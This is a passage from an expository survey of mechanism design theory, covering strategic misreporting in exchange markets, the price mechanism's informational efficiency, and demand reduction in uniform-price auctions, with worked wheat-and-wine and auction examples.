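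A mechanism that doesn't have to be efficient can fix the price in advance. Suppose wheat and wine always trade one for one, each trader says how much to swap, and the smaller amount is traded. Nobody can gain by lying, because no report changes the price. But if the farmer really did value wheat twice as much as wine, she would refuse to trade, although both would gain at a price of 3. Jackson and Barbera (1995) proved that truthful rules in exchange economies have to work much like this, with trade at a limited number of preset proportions. They also found that such rules remain inefficient however large the economy grows.

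Allowing payments in money partly solves the problem. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each participant for the loss their presence causes to others. If utility is value minus payment, the mechanism is efficient and reporting truthfully is each participant's best choice. However, the payments generally do not sum to zero. An auction's seller can keep the surplus, but traders who trade only with one another have nobody to absorb a surplus or cover a shortfall. For one class of such economies, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy-proofness and Pareto-efficiency in quasi-linear exchange economies*, again found that only dictatorships are both efficient and truthful, though the result requires some additional conditions if there are more than two traders. A related impossibility holds for one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value.

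### Which trades can be equilibria

The impossibility theorem shows that somebody will have a reason to lie. Hurwicz studied what happens under the price mechanism when everybody lies, and presented an answer at Berkeley in 1974. Thomson states Hurwicz's theorem, proves a similar one for public goods, and outlines how the same steps apply to ordinary goods, even when several prices clear the market. Otani and Sicilian (1982) independently found similar results in *Equilibrium allocations of Walrasian preference games*.

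In their game, each trader reports an *offer curve*, which shows the trade the trader would choose at each price. The curve must fit some set of preferences and the goods the trader is known to own. The mechanism finds a price at which the two reported curves meet and carries out that trade. The theorem describes the Nash equilibria of this game.

Let $\omega_i$ be the goods trader $i$ starts with, and $t_i(p)$ the trade that $i$ truly wants at price $p$. An allocation reached at price $p$ is an equilibrium outcome exactly when each trader ends up with

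$$z_i = \omega_i + k_i\, t_i(p), \qquad 0 \le k_i \le 1.$$

In these outcomes, both traders trade in the direction they want, and neither trades more than they truly want at that price. In the usual diagram, the outcomes fill the lens-shaped area between the two true offer curves. In the wheat market, the farmer truly wants to sell half her wheat at any price, and the winemaker half his wine. The area is therefore a square, containing every swap of up to half the wheat for up to half the wine.

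Nobody trades more than they want to at the going price. If the farmer were selling too much wheat, she could report less willingness to sell. She would then normally sell less and get a higher price, both of which she would like. Thomson's argument also covers unusual buyers who want more wheat when its price rises.

A farmer who sells too little would like both a higher price and a larger sale, but she has to give up some of one to get more of the other. The winemaker's report can make either change unattractive.

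Take a swap of 1/4 unit of wheat for 1/4 unit of wine. Suppose the winemaker reports that the first bit of wheat is worth 5/4 units of wine per unit to him, that this value falls steadily to 1 by the time he has 1/4 unit, and that any further wheat is worth only 1/2. The farmer can then bring about any trade on the resulting offer curve by choosing her own report.

| Wheat the farmer sells | Price in wine | Wine she receives | Her true utility |
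|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 9/8 | 9/64 | 0.123 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.188 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.125 |

Selling a quarter is her best choice. If she makes the same kind of report about wine, selling a quarter is also the winemaker's best choice, and the reports form an equilibrium. Each trader keeps 3/4 of one good, gets 1/4 of the other, and has a utility of 3/16. Both would like to swap another quarter at the same price, but a trader who offers more faces a partner who claims to have little use for it. Similar reports can support other points in the lens, with a different price and a different quantity at which each trader's reported interest drops.

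The efficient outcome, with half of each good for each trader, is also in the lens, but only false reports can sustain it as an equilibrium. If the winemaker told the truth, the farmer would exploit him as before. He can prevent this by reporting that he will trade only at prices very close to 1. Since the farmer can then barely move the price, she does best by selling half her wheat. A similar report from her has the same effect on him.

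### How much the traders can lose

Utilities of 3/16 and 1/4 are hard to compare because the scale is arbitrary, but the loss can be measured in goods. A trader with 43.3 percent of all the wheat and 43.3 percent of all the wine would also have a utility of 3/16. The two traders could be as well off with about 87 percent of the goods, so swapping a quarter instead of half wastes as much as destroying 13 percent of everything.

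Other equilibria are far worse. In one, the traders swap 1 percent of the wheat for 1 percent of the wine, which is as wasteful as destroying 80 percent of both goods. Not trading at all, which leaves both with a utility of zero, is also an equilibrium, because a trader who reports interest gains nothing if the other reports none. For auctions, Babaioff and colleagues proved that equilibria achieve at least a quarter of the best possible welfare. Their seller puts every item up for sale, whereas the farmer and the winemaker can both hold back their goods.

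The theorem doesn't predict how much of this loss will occur, because it gives no reason to expect one point in the lens over another. It also assumes that each trader knows the other's report well enough to find the best reply. A farmer who knows little about the winemaker could easily ask too high a price and lose the sale. Still, every trade in this market's lens except the truthful outcome is inefficient, because the shares of wheat and wine sold must add up to 1 for efficiency and neither can exceed 1/2.

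In *Existence of Equilibrium for Walrasian Endowment Games*, Safra (1983) reports that Otani and Sicilian extended Hurwicz's result to more goods or more traders, although the general case remained unclear. The set of equilibria does not shrink even if the economy contains many copies of each trader. Thomson also found that the equilibria of the *Lindahl mechanism*, which charges each person an individual price for a public good, form a similar lens. By this measure, a market in ordinary goods was about as open to manipulation as the Lindahl mechanism, which economists had long distrusted.

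### Several clearing prices and hidden stocks

Two reported offer curves can meet at more than one point, so a trader may not know which trade will take place. For instance, if both traders report that wheat and wine are worth the same to them, any one-for-one swap clears the market. Hurwicz excluded pairs of reports with several clearing outcomes. Otani and Sicilian assumed that traders judge a report by its best possible outcome.

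Thomson showed that the answer does not depend on such choices. Given the other trader's curve, a trader can pick any point on it and report a curve that meets it only there, by reporting preferences that make almost any price other than the one at that point unacceptable. Traders therefore never have to risk the mechanism picking a clearing price they dislike.

Traders may also lie about what they own. Thomson's examples are farmers who destroy crops to raise the price and oil companies that give false figures for their reserves. Suppose the mechanism uses our two traders' true utilities, both $x \cdot y$, but relies on the stocks they declare. If the farmer declares $e$ units of wheat and the winemaker $f$ units of wine, the mechanism has them swap $e/2$ for $f/2$. As long as the farmer declares some wheat, declaring less lets her give up less wheat for the same amount of wine, because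 the price of wheat rises. The winemaker has the same incentive, so there is no equilibrium with trade.

This is an extreme case. In other economies, Thomson found that such games have equilibria close to the truthful outcome, and that their location depends on the details of preferences. Safra proved that equilibria with trade exist near the truthful outcome when there are enough traders.

### Why economists kept the price mechanism

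Hurwicz's theorem requires truth to be the best report whatever others do. Economists soon found mechanisms that meet a less demanding goal, efficient Nash equilibria, and in 1977 Eric Maskin gave a general method for constructing them. Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that his method requires each trader to report everybody's preferences, so the messages get longer as the number of traders grows. They also note that in exchange economies, a slight deviation by one person can badly hurt the others, who may even lose everything they own.

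The price mechanism needs remarkably little communication. To check whether a proposed trade is an equilibrium, the farmer and the winemaker need only two numbers, the price and the amount of wheat. Each compares these with their own preferences and answers yes or no. With $n$ traders and $\ell$ goods, the mechanism needs $\ell - 1$ relative prices, and $\ell - 1$ quantities for every trader but one. The remaining quantities follow from the budgets and from the requirement that the market clears. The total is

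$$(\ell - 1) + (n-1)(\ell - 1) = n(\ell - 1),$$

or 900 numbers for 100 traders and 10 goods.

Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter showed in the 1970s that, under some technical conditions, no mechanism can reach efficient outcomes with fewer numbers than the price mechanism. Jordan's *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely* (1982) showed that, again under technical conditions, only the price mechanism achieves this minimum among mechanisms that always reach an efficient outcome and leave nobody worse off than without trade. This gave economists a strong reason to keep studying and using it. But the result assumes that traders answer truthfully, so it does not weaken Hurwicz's objection.

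Postlewaite and Schmeidler see other advantages in a game where traders report demand functions and the mechanism clears the reported market. Traders only have to predict the sum of the others' reports to find their own best report. The game's "serious defect", in their view, is that its Nash equilibria can be far from the truthful outcome. But traders who report their true demand can never be worse off than if they had not traded, whatever the others report. The farmer's lie cut the truthful winemaker's utility from 1/4 to 1/8, but that utility would have been zero without trade.

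## Large exchange economies, 1976 to 2019

The farmer in the wheat market could double the price because she owned all the wheat. One farmer among thousands would barely move the price by holding some wheat back, so she would have little reason to lie. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) turned this reply to Hurwicz into a theorem. A first version had circulated in December 1973, the year after Hurwicz's paper appeared.

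### More farmers and more winemakers

Economists often study large markets by copying small ones. A *replica economy* contains $k$ copies of every trader in a base economy, each with the same preferences and goods as the original. Copying multiplies true supply and demand by $k$ at every price, so the truthful clearing price stays the same.

The wheat market copied $k$ times has $k$ farmers and $k$ winemakers, each with one unit to trade and the same utility, $x \cdot y$. If everyone is truthful, each still sells half their unit at a price of 1 and gets a utility of 1/4.

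Now let one farmer offer $s$ units of wheat at any price, as a person with utility $x^{1-s}y^{s}$ would. The winemakers still spend $k/2$ units of wine, while the farmers together offer $(k-1)/2 + s$ units of wheat. The price is therefore $k/(k-1+2s)$, and the farmer's true utility is

$$\frac{k\,s(1-s)}{k-1+2s}.$$

This is largest at $s = \tfrac12\big(\sqrt{k^2-1} - (k-1)\big)$. No other kind of report does better, because whatever she reports, she sells some amount of wheat at the price that amount produces.

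| Farmers ($k$) | Wheat she offers | Price | Her utility | Gain over truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | extremely high | almost 0.5 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 0.366 | 1.155 | 0.268 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0.475 | 1.005 | 0.2506 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.4975 | 1.00005 | 0.250006 | 0.0025% |

A single farmer is an extreme case because the winemaker spends half his wine whatever the price, so she can get that half for a few grains of wheat. If there were two farmers and one offered only a few grains, the other would get almost all of that wine. The 7.2 percent gain at $k=2$ is worth as much to the misreporting farmer as 3.5 percent more of both goods.

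With ten times as many traders, the farmer understates her supply by about a tenth as much and gains about a hundredth as much. In *Convergence to Price-Taking Behavior in a Simple Market*, Rustichini found similar rates for misreports and price effects among buyers and sellers who know only their own values.

The number of competing sellers matters here, rather than the total number of traders. If there are more winemakers but only one farmer, she can still almost double her utility by selling next to nothing.

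### The theorem and the continuity condition

Postlewaite and Roberts proved that in replica economies, the most a trader can gain by misreporting goes to zero as the number of copies grows, if everybody else is truthful. The same holds for economies that grow in other ways, as long as they approach a limit at which the set of clearing prices changes continuously. If several prices would clear the market under truthful reports, the gain is measured relative to the one the trader likes best. Thomson considers this comparison appropriate only for optimistic traders.

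A farmer with one unit of wheat can withhold at most one unit. At any price her misreport produces, the other traders' supply and demand can differ only by the amount she trades. With thousands of traders, this difference is close to zero per person, so the market would almost clear without her at that price. If clearing prices respond continuously, the price must be close to one that would clear the market if she reported truthfully. Even the best bundle she could afford at the new price is then hardly better than what she would get by telling the truth.

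This reasoning fails if the others' supply and demand almost coincide over a range of prices. Suppose they differ by less than a quarter of a unit at every price between 1 and 1.2, however many traders there are. A farmer can then move the price a long way by changing her offer slightly, even in a huge market. The gap per trader shrinks to zero as the economy grows, so the limit economy clears at every price in the range, although each finite economy may clear at only one.

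Postlewaite and Roberts constructed an economy in which one trader's gain from misreporting demand never disappears, even as the number of traders grows. According to Thomson, the traders' preferences are well behaved but happen to "match up" in a peculiar way. Replica economies avoid the problem because copying the traders also multiplies any gap between their supply and demand.

Some theorists assume a continuum of traders, each too small to affect any price. In these models, the conflict Hurwicz found between truthful reporting and efficiency disappears. *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (Hammond, 2004) surveys theorems in which truthfulness and efficiency, together with some technical conditions, help to single out the Walrasian mechanism.

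### When everybody misreports

The theorem implies that truthful reporting is an *approximate equilibrium* of a large market, in which no trader can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. Thomson thought traders might well settle on it, since such a small gain wouldn't be worth the effort of working out the best lie. But he doubted that a large market would have only this kind of equilibrium. Each trader may distort their report only slightly, but thousands of slight distortions can add up and make the price more sensitive to any one trader's offer, which gives everyone a reason to distort a little more.

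In the wheat market, this process can stop almost at once. If all the traders offer fixed amounts and there are $k$ of each type, they are in equilibrium when each offers $(k-1)/(2k-1)$ of what they own. With ten of each type this is 0.474, just below the 0.475 that one farmer would offer if the rest were truthful. The loss is equivalent to destroying 0.14 percent of all the goods, compared with 5.7 percent when there are two of each type.

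Other reports can support far worse equilibria, because Hurwicz's lens does not shrink when both traders are copied. Thomson's proof can start from any equilibrium of the two-trader market, such as the one in which the farmer and the winemaker swap only a quarter unit each. Let $S(p)$ be the wheat that this farmer offers at price $p$, according to her false report, and $D(p)$ the wheat that the winemaker asks for according to his. In the larger market, Thomson has each farmer and each winemaker report a blend of the two:

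$$S_k = \frac{kS + (k-1)D}{2k-1}, \qquad D_k = \frac{kD + (k-1)S}{2k-1}.$$

Each farmer faces the demand of the $k$ winemakers minus the supply of the other $k-1$ farmers, which is $kD_k - (k-1)S_k = D$. She therefore has the same choices as the single farmer did, and selling a quarter is again her best choice. The same is true of each winemaker.

The totals at a price of 1.1 show how these reports preserve her influence.

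| Reports | Traders of each type | Wheat asked for | Wheat offered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 10 | 4.55 | 5.00 | 0.45 |
| Truthful | 100 | 45.45 | 50.00 | 4.55 |
| Thomson's | 10 | 1.87 | 1.91 | 0.04 |
| Thomson's | 100 | 18.84 | 18.88 | 0.04 |

To raise the price to 1.1, a farmer has to reduce her offer at that price by the size of the gap. In the truthful market with ten farmers, this means withdrawing nearly all of the half unit she would offer, and with a hundred farmers it is impossible. Under Thomson's reports, withdrawing 0.04 units is enough with either number of farmers. She does not want to do this, because she would lose more by selling less than she would gain from the higher price. But if she offered more, the price would fall steeply.

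If one farmer told the truth in this market, she would sell half her wheat at a price of about 1/2, and her utility would fall by a third, from 0.188 to 0.125. Postlewaite and Roberts's theorem also applies when the other traders lie, but only if clearing prices respond continuously to the reports. That condition fails here because reported supply and demand come ever closer together over a range of prices as the market grows. The lies produce this overlap, whereas Postlewaite and Roberts had to build it into the traders' true preferences.

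The loss in this equilibrium is still equivalent to destroying 13 percent of all the goods, however many traders there are. Thomson points to similar findings by other economists. Robert Wilson, for example, studied bidders who submit demand schedules for a contract and found equilibria far from the truthful outcome in large markets, even though only one side behaved strategically.

Thomson's equilibrium requires traders to know exactly how many others there are. In the market with a hundred of each type, one extra farmer would add 0.19 units to supply at a price of 1.1, nearly five times the gap. Nobody in a real market of that size could rely on such precise matching. Cole and Tao (2018), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, make the same objection to bad equilibria that survive in large auctions.

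### Conditions on preferences and beliefs

One way to rule out such cases is to assume that supply and demand don't become too evenly matched, as Otani and Sicilian (1990) did in *Limit properties of equilibrium allocations of Walrasian strategic games*. They first found that when a series of finite economies approaches a limit, their equilibria may approach an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the limit economy.

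They then showed that in a sufficiently large economy, the truthful outcome is robust to manipulation if demand is smooth and average excess demand is *regular* in the limit. Excess demand is demand minus supply, and regularity normally means that it changes at a nonzero rate as the price passes through a clearing level. The wheat market meets this condition when traders report truthfully, because at a price of 1.1 each farmer offers 0.045 units more than each winemaker wants, whatever the size of the market. Under Thomson's reports, this difference falls towards zero as the number of traders grows.

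Jackson and Manelli (1997), in *Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies*, looked at what traders believe instead of assuming a Nash equilibrium. In their model, a trader may report any demand function that does at least as well as reporting truthfully in some situation the trader finds plausible. Under certain conditions, if the economy is large enough, every price that clears the market under reported demand is close to one that clears it under true demand, and the resulting allocations are nearly competitive.

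This conclusion covers all the outcomes that such reports can produce, including the worst, but it requires restrictions on beliefs, as the 1994 working paper states. If a farmer thinks Thomson's reports are plausible, she has a reason to offer only a quarter of her wheat. But if she expects nine other farmers and ten winemakers to be roughly truthful, offering a quarter would give her a utility of 0.197 instead of 0.25. The theorem therefore applies to traders who don't expect the others' reports to match up so as to give a single trader great influence.

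Cole and Tao describe another result, which assumes that every trader is small and tells the truth with some positive probability. Under further technical conditions, a large economy is then very likely to reach an outcome where no alternative would make every trader better off by more than a small amount. This is weaker than a bound on the price of anarchy, because a different outcome could still greatly benefit most traders, as long as at least one trader would gain little or nothing.

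### Strategy-proofness in the large

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if each participant does best by telling the truth, whatever the others report. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposed a weaker requirement for choosing between mechanisms that are not strategy-proof. Roughly, telling the truth must be best for anyone who takes the mechanism's prices as given.

To make this precise, call everything private about a trader, including preferences and possessions, the trader's *type*. Suppose the other $n-1$ traders' reports are independent draws from a probability distribution $m$, and let $\phi^n(t, m)$ be the random outcome for a trader who reports type $t$. The mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every $m$ that gives each type a positive probability and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a market size beyond which

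$$u_t[\phi^n(t,m)] \;\ge\; u_t[\phi^n(t',m)] - \varepsilon$$

for every true type $t$ and every false report $t'$. In other words, lying can raise expected utility by no more than $\varepsilon$.

The Walrasian mechanism meets this requirement because it is *envy-free*. Everybody faces the same prices, and a truthful trader gets their favourite trade at those prices, so they have no reason to want anybody else's.

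Azevedo and Budish proved that any envy-free mechanism is strategy-proof in the large. When many people report each type, a trader who falsely reports $t'$ can expect almost the same outcome as somebody who would have reported $t'$ anyway. For example, if 10,000 traders each have an even chance of reporting as a farmer, the number of farmers typically varies by about 50 either way, so one extra report barely changes the probability of each possible total. In an envy-free mechanism, no trader prefers another's outcome to their own, so a trader can expect to gain almost nothing by lying.

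The random mix of traders also largely replaces the continuity that Postlewaite and Roberts relied on. Reports that match up exactly in one market will usually not match up when the mix of traders is slightly different. Because a type includes possessions, the result covers farmers who hide part of their harvest. Azevedo and Budish (2017, supplementary appendix) apply the theorem to exchange economies, assuming that there is always a competitive equilibrium in which traders of the same type make the same trade.

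Auctions in which winners pay their own bids fail the test. Suppose there are so many bidders that everyone can predict that the lowest winning bid for a unit will be about 5. A buyer who values one unit at 8 gains nothing by bidding 8 but almost 3 by bidding slightly above 5. Adding more bidders does not reduce the gain from underbidding, and a truthful winner envies those who won with lower bids. If all winners instead paid a uniform price of 5, the buyer would gain 3 by bidding 8 and would have no reason to bid less.

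The definition covers one trader's choice against a given distribution of reports, so it does not imply a bound on welfare in equilibrium. Cole and Tao also point out that the result for exchange economies requires a finite set of types that stays the same as the market grows. Their own model allows an unlimited range of reports but covers a narrower class of markets.

Another substantial assumption is *full support*, which means that every type has a positive probability. It excludes the market with one farmer and thousands of winemakers, because the number of farmers must grow with the market. Without this assumption, a trader might be the only person ever to report a certain type and would have nobody to swap places with.

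Researchers who apply the result to actual auctions have to assume that the bidders are small. In *Package Bids in Combinatorial Electricity Auctions*, Hübner and Hug (2025) rely on the result to advise participants in European power auctions on how to bid. They assume that clearing prices exist and that no participant can influence them. They call these assumptions strong, but cite earlier studies and conversations with people in the industry as evidence that the assumptions are reasonable approximations.

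A trader whose holdings grow with the market keeps their influence. If one farmer owns half of all the wheat and everyone else is truthful, she gains 7.2 percent from her best misreport, even if thousands of others share the remaining half. This is exactly the same gain as in the market with two farmers.

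## Buyers who want many units, 1979 to 2026

In US Treasury auctions, the five largest bidders typically buy nearly half of the securities on offer, according to Ausubel and colleagues. Theorems that assume each trader is too small to affect the price are of little use for bidders of this size. The Treasury uses a *uniform-price auction*, in which every winner pays the same price for each identical unit. Bidders state how much they would pay for a first unit, a second unit and so on, and the auctioneer accepts the highest bids until the units run out.

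### The bid that sets the price

Suppose the price is the highest losing bid. A buyer who wants one unit submits one bid, and if it wins, some other bid sets the price. The buyer's bid therefore determines only whether they get the unit, and by bidding their true value they get it exactly when the price is worth paying.

When a buyer bids for two units and wins only one, the losing bid can set the price the buyer pays. Suppose two units are for sale. The buyer values one unit at 10 and a second at 8, and a rival bids 9 and 3. If the buyer bids truthfully, the bids of 10 and 9 win and the buyer's losing bid of 8 sets the price, so the buyer gains 2. Without that losing bid, the price would be 3 and the buyer would gain 7.

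Misreporting the value of the first unit has no such advantage. Markakis and Telelis (2012) show in *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* that any such misreport is *weakly dominated*, meaning that another bid never does worse and sometimes does better. So is bidding more for any unit than it is worth. Some markets instead set the price at the lowest winning bid, which gives even a buyer of one unit some reason to bid low. If bidders submit smooth demand curves for a divisible good, the two rules give the same price.

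An example from Ausubel and colleagues shows how much buyers may understate their demand. Two bidders compete for two units. Each values both units equally, at an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 and unknown to the other. In one equilibrium, each bids their true value for the first unit and zero for the second, so each gets a unit for free.

To see why neither bids more, take a bidder with a value of 80 who raises the second bid from 0 to 1. There is a 1 percent chance that the rival's value is below 1, in which case the bidder wins another unit worth 80. This adds about 0.79 to the expected gain. In the other 99 percent of cases, the bidder pays 1 for a unit that would have been free, which costs 0.99. For a bidder with value $v$, raising the second bid $b$ changes the expected gain at the rate

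$$(v-b)\cdot\frac{1}{100} - \Big(1-\frac{b}{100}\Big) = \frac{v-100}{100},$$

which is negative for every value below 100.

The efficient outcome would give both units to the bidder who values them more, for an expected welfare of 133.33. Giving each bidder one unit yields only 100, so this equilibrium loses a quarter of the possible welfare. Expected revenue falls from 66.67 to zero.

The same auction also has an efficient equilibrium in which both bidders bid truthfully for both units. Each wins both units or neither, so no winner's own bid sets the price. But this equilibrium disappears if a second unit is worth even slightly less than the first. Ausubel and colleagues show that the zero-price outcome is then the only symmetric equilibrium in which bids rise with values. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) had already found that bidders in uniform-price auctions frequently underbid for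 their second unit and pay very low prices.

### Wilson's shares

Wilson (1979), in *Auctions of Shares*, studied bidders who can buy fractions of an asset. His simplest case assumes that all $n$ bidders know that the whole asset is worth $v$. If the seller offered it only as a whole, competition would push the price up to $v$. Brunnermeier (2007), in *Asset Pricing under Asymmetric Information*, shows that when the seller divides it, there is an equilibrium in which each bidder asks for the share

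$$x(p) = \frac{1}{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{2p}{nv}\Big)$$

at price $p$. Everyone gets $1/n$ of the asset, and the price is only $v/2$.

Suppose ten bidders want shares of an asset worth 100. At a price of 50, each asks for 10 percent. At 60, nine of them together ask for 88 percent, so the tenth gets only 12 percent by pushing the price that high. The tenth bidder's profit falls from 5 to 4.8 because the higher price applies to the entire purchase. Cutting the purchase to 8 percent would lower the price to 40, but the profit would again be 4.8.

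More bidders don't necessarily help the seller, since the formula gives a price of 50 for any number of them. Other schedules support any price from zero up to, but not including, the full value. As in Thomson's equilibria for the wheat market, the bidders' reports respond so little to the price that each bidder can still strongly influence it.

None of these low prices wastes any value, because everyone values the asset equally and every way of dividing it is efficient.

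Wilson's low prices depend on bidders knowing exactly how much is for sale. If everyone knows that the price will be 50, a bidder can ask for almost any quantity at 60 without having to buy it, which can discourage others from bidding more. If the supply is uncertain, the price might be 60, so each part of the bidder's schedule has to be a sensible choice. Klemperer and Meyer (1989), in *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, studied the same problem for firms that choose supply schedules. They found that there are an enormous number of equilibria without uncertainty, but that enough uncertainty about demand can leave only one.

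### Price impact in a linear model

Equilibria are usually too complicated to calculate when each bidder has a list of private values (Kasberger and Woodward, 2025). One solution is to assume that demand schedules are straight lines. The method comes mainly from Klemperer and Meyer's work on supply schedules and Albert Kyle's 1989 model of informed financial traders.

Let there be $n \ge 3$ traders. Trader $i$ has a marginal value of $v_i - \lambda q$ after buying $q$ units, where $v_i$ is private and $\lambda > 0$ is the same for everybody. A negative $q$ means that the trader sells. Suppose each trader submits a schedule of the form $q_i = c\,(v_i - p)$, with the slope $c$ to be found.

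If a trader wants one more unit, the price must rise until the other $n-1$ traders together give up that unit. The required rise, or *price impact*, is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{(n-1)c}.$$

Another unit therefore costs the trader the price $p$ plus an extra $\mu$ on each of the $q$ units already bought. The trader stops buying when

$$v_i - \lambda q = p + \mu q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q = \frac{v_i-p}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

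The slope of this schedule is $1/(\lambda+\mu)$, which must equal the assumed $c$. Solving the two equations gives

$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{n-2}, \qquad c = \frac{n-2}{(n-1)\lambda}.$$

A price-taker's schedule would have a slope of $1/\lambda$, so strategic traders ask for only $(n-2)/(n-1)$ of what they want at each price. They don't need to know the others' values, which affect the level of the price but not how fast it rises as a trader buys more. With two traders, the equations have no solution, because each would want to respond less to the price than the other.

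When the traders deal only with one another, purchases and sales must cancel out. The price is then the average of the $v_i$, as it would be if everyone were truthful. But each trader buys or sells only $(n-2)/(n-1)$ of the efficient amount.

The first units traded bring the largest gains, so trading a fraction $\theta$ of the efficient amount achieves $2\theta-\theta^2$ of the possible gains. The share lost is

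$$(1-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}.$$

| Traders | Share of the efficient amount traded | Share of the gains lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 75% | 6.25% |
| 11 | 90% | 1% |
| 101 | 99% | 0.01% |

In *Strategic Supply Function Competition with Private Information* (2011), Vives found the same rates in a richer model, where sellers have private information about their costs. As the number of sellers $n$ grows, each seller misstates its bid by an amount proportional to $1/n$, and the welfare loss is proportional to $1/n^2$. But if costs are positively correlated, private information gives sellers more market power than they would have if everyone knew all the costs.

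The model also applies when a seller offers a fixed supply. Suppose five bidders compete for 30 units, with $\lambda = 1$.

| | Everyone truthful | Linear equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Units for the bidder with $v_i = 14$ | 10 | 9 |
| Units for the bidder with $v_i = 11$ | 7 | 6.75 |
| Units for the bidder with $v_i = 10$ | 6 | 6 |
| Units for the bidder with $v_i = 9$ | 5 | 5.25 |
| Units for the bidder with $v_i = 6$ | 2 | 3 |
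| Price | 4 | 2 |
| Revenue | 120 | 60 |
| Welfare | 227 | 225.9 |

The seller loses half the revenue, but welfare falls by less than half a percent. All 30 units are still sold, and those that go to different bidders go to ones who value them only slightly less. An equal split would give a welfare of 210, so an efficient division can add at most 17. The loss of about 1.06 is 6.25 percent of that 17, which matches the formula.

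Large buyers understate their demand more than small ones do, so the bidder with the highest value wins too little and the one with the lowest value wins too much. Ausubel and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of uniform pricing, because it leaves room for smaller competitors.

### The inefficiency theorem

The linear model describes one equilibrium among bidders with equally steep demand. Ausubel and colleagues asked whether a uniform-price auction could have any fully efficient equilibrium when bidders may differ in size. Their theorem concerns a divisible good and bidders, each of whom values every unit equally up to a fixed limit, called the bidder's *capacity*. It assumes that no bidder has enough capacity for the whole supply, but that any bidder's rivals together do.

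Bidders receive private signals, and a higher signal means a higher value. A bidder's value may also depend on what others know. Winning many units can then be a bad sign, because it suggests that others think the good is worth less. The theorem assumes that winning more units is never better news about the good's value than winning fewer.

Under these assumptions, an efficient equilibrium exists only if bidders with the same signal expect the same value from winning a small quantity, and all bidders have equal capacities that divide the supply exactly. Almost all combinations of capacities fail the second condition. For example, the US Treasury limits a bidder's total position to 35 percent of an issue. Equal capacities of 35 percent would fail because two bidders at the limit would leave only 30 percent for a third.

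The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow with four bidders who can each take up to 40 percent and know their own values.

1. In an efficient outcome, a bidder with a slightly higher value than a rival must fill their entire capacity before the rival gets anything. The bidder's lowest bid must therefore be at least as high as the rival's highest. Since the two values can be arbitrarily close, each bidder must bid the same amount for every unit, and all bidders must use the same rule.
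2. If the rivals bid this way, their combined purchases come in blocks of 40 percent. A bid for the first few percent then never sets the price, so the bidder should bid the true value for it, like a buyer who wants only one unit. By the first step, the bidder must also bid the true value for everything else.
3. But now suppose the four values are 10, 9, 8 and 5. The first two bidders take 40 percent each, and the third gets the remaining 20 percent at a price of 8, which is the third bidder's own bid. This bidder could keep bidding 8 for the first 20 percent and bid a little less for the rest, and would get the same quantity at a lower price.

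The third bidder doesn't know the others' values, so bidding lower risks losing units. Lowering the later bids by a small amount $\varepsilon$ produces an expected saving proportional to $\varepsilon$. The bidder loses units only if a rival's value falls within a gap of width $\varepsilon$, and those units would have brought a profit of at most $\varepsilon$ each. The expected loss is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller than the saving when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

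If every bidder's capacity were 50 percent of the supply, the top two bidders would win all the units and the third would set the price without winning any. No bidder would then gain from bidding less on later units.

The theorem covers every equilibrium but doesn't measure how much welfare is lost. It also assumes that bidders don't know one another's values. Markakis and Telelis describe an efficient equilibrium for the case where bidders do know them and additional units are never worth more than earlier ones. In this equilibrium, bidders report their true values for the units they should win and zero for all others. But a loser's bid of zero for a first unit is weakly dominated, like buyer A's report of no interest in either item. If bidders avoid dominated bids, demand reduction can waste value, though Markakis and Telelis proved that equilibria with known values and no randomization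 then achieve at least 63 percent of the maximum welfare.

### Quantity limits and a single bid

Some markets don't let bidders name different prices for different units. *Uniform price auction with quantity constraints* (Yoon, 2024) gives the example of Colombia's electricity market, where suppliers offer the entire capacity of a generating unit at one price. In Yoon's model, each buyer names a single price for all the units they want, up to a limit that everyone knows. The lowest winning bid sets the price.

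Buyers can still reduce their demand by bidding low on everything and accepting what the others leave. Suppose a seller offers one divisible unit. One buyer can use all of it and values it at 1 per unit. A second can use at most 0.6 and values it at 0.7 per unit. To take everything, the first buyer would have to pay about 0.7 and would gain 0.3. If the first buyer bids zero instead, the second takes 0.6 and the first gets the other 0.4 for free, gaining 0.4. Welfare falls from 1 to 0.82.

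If the second buyer's value were only 0.5, the first would buy every unit, for a gain of 0.5. The price stays low only if outbidding the rival costs more than the additional units are worth.

When no buyer can take the whole supply, Yoon concludes that only a low-price equilibrium is possible, setting aside cases where the buyers' limits fit the supply exactly. One winner gets only the units the others leave, and the price is below every winner's value. The outcome may still be efficient. In another of his examples, three units are for sale, and three buyers value each unit at 1, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The first two want two units each and the third wants one. In one equilibrium, the first buyer gets two units and the second gets one, for the maximum welfare of 2.5. In another, the first gets one and the second gets two, and welfare is only 2. The price is 0.1 in both.

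Yoon also designed an ascending auction that selects the efficient outcome in this example. As the price rises, the third buyer drops out at 0.1. The second buyer then compares buying two units at the current price with buying one at 0.1, and drops out at 0.3. The first buyer would drop out only at 0.55. Once the second buyer drops out, the auction ends and the price returns to 0.1.

Yoon shows that each buyer in this auction has a dominant strategy, so buyers don't need to know one another's values. But the outcome can still be inefficient. In the earlier example with one divisible unit, the buyer with the higher value would drop out at 0.6 and accept 0.4 units for free, so welfare would again be 0.82.

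### Bidding against truthful rivals in a clock auction

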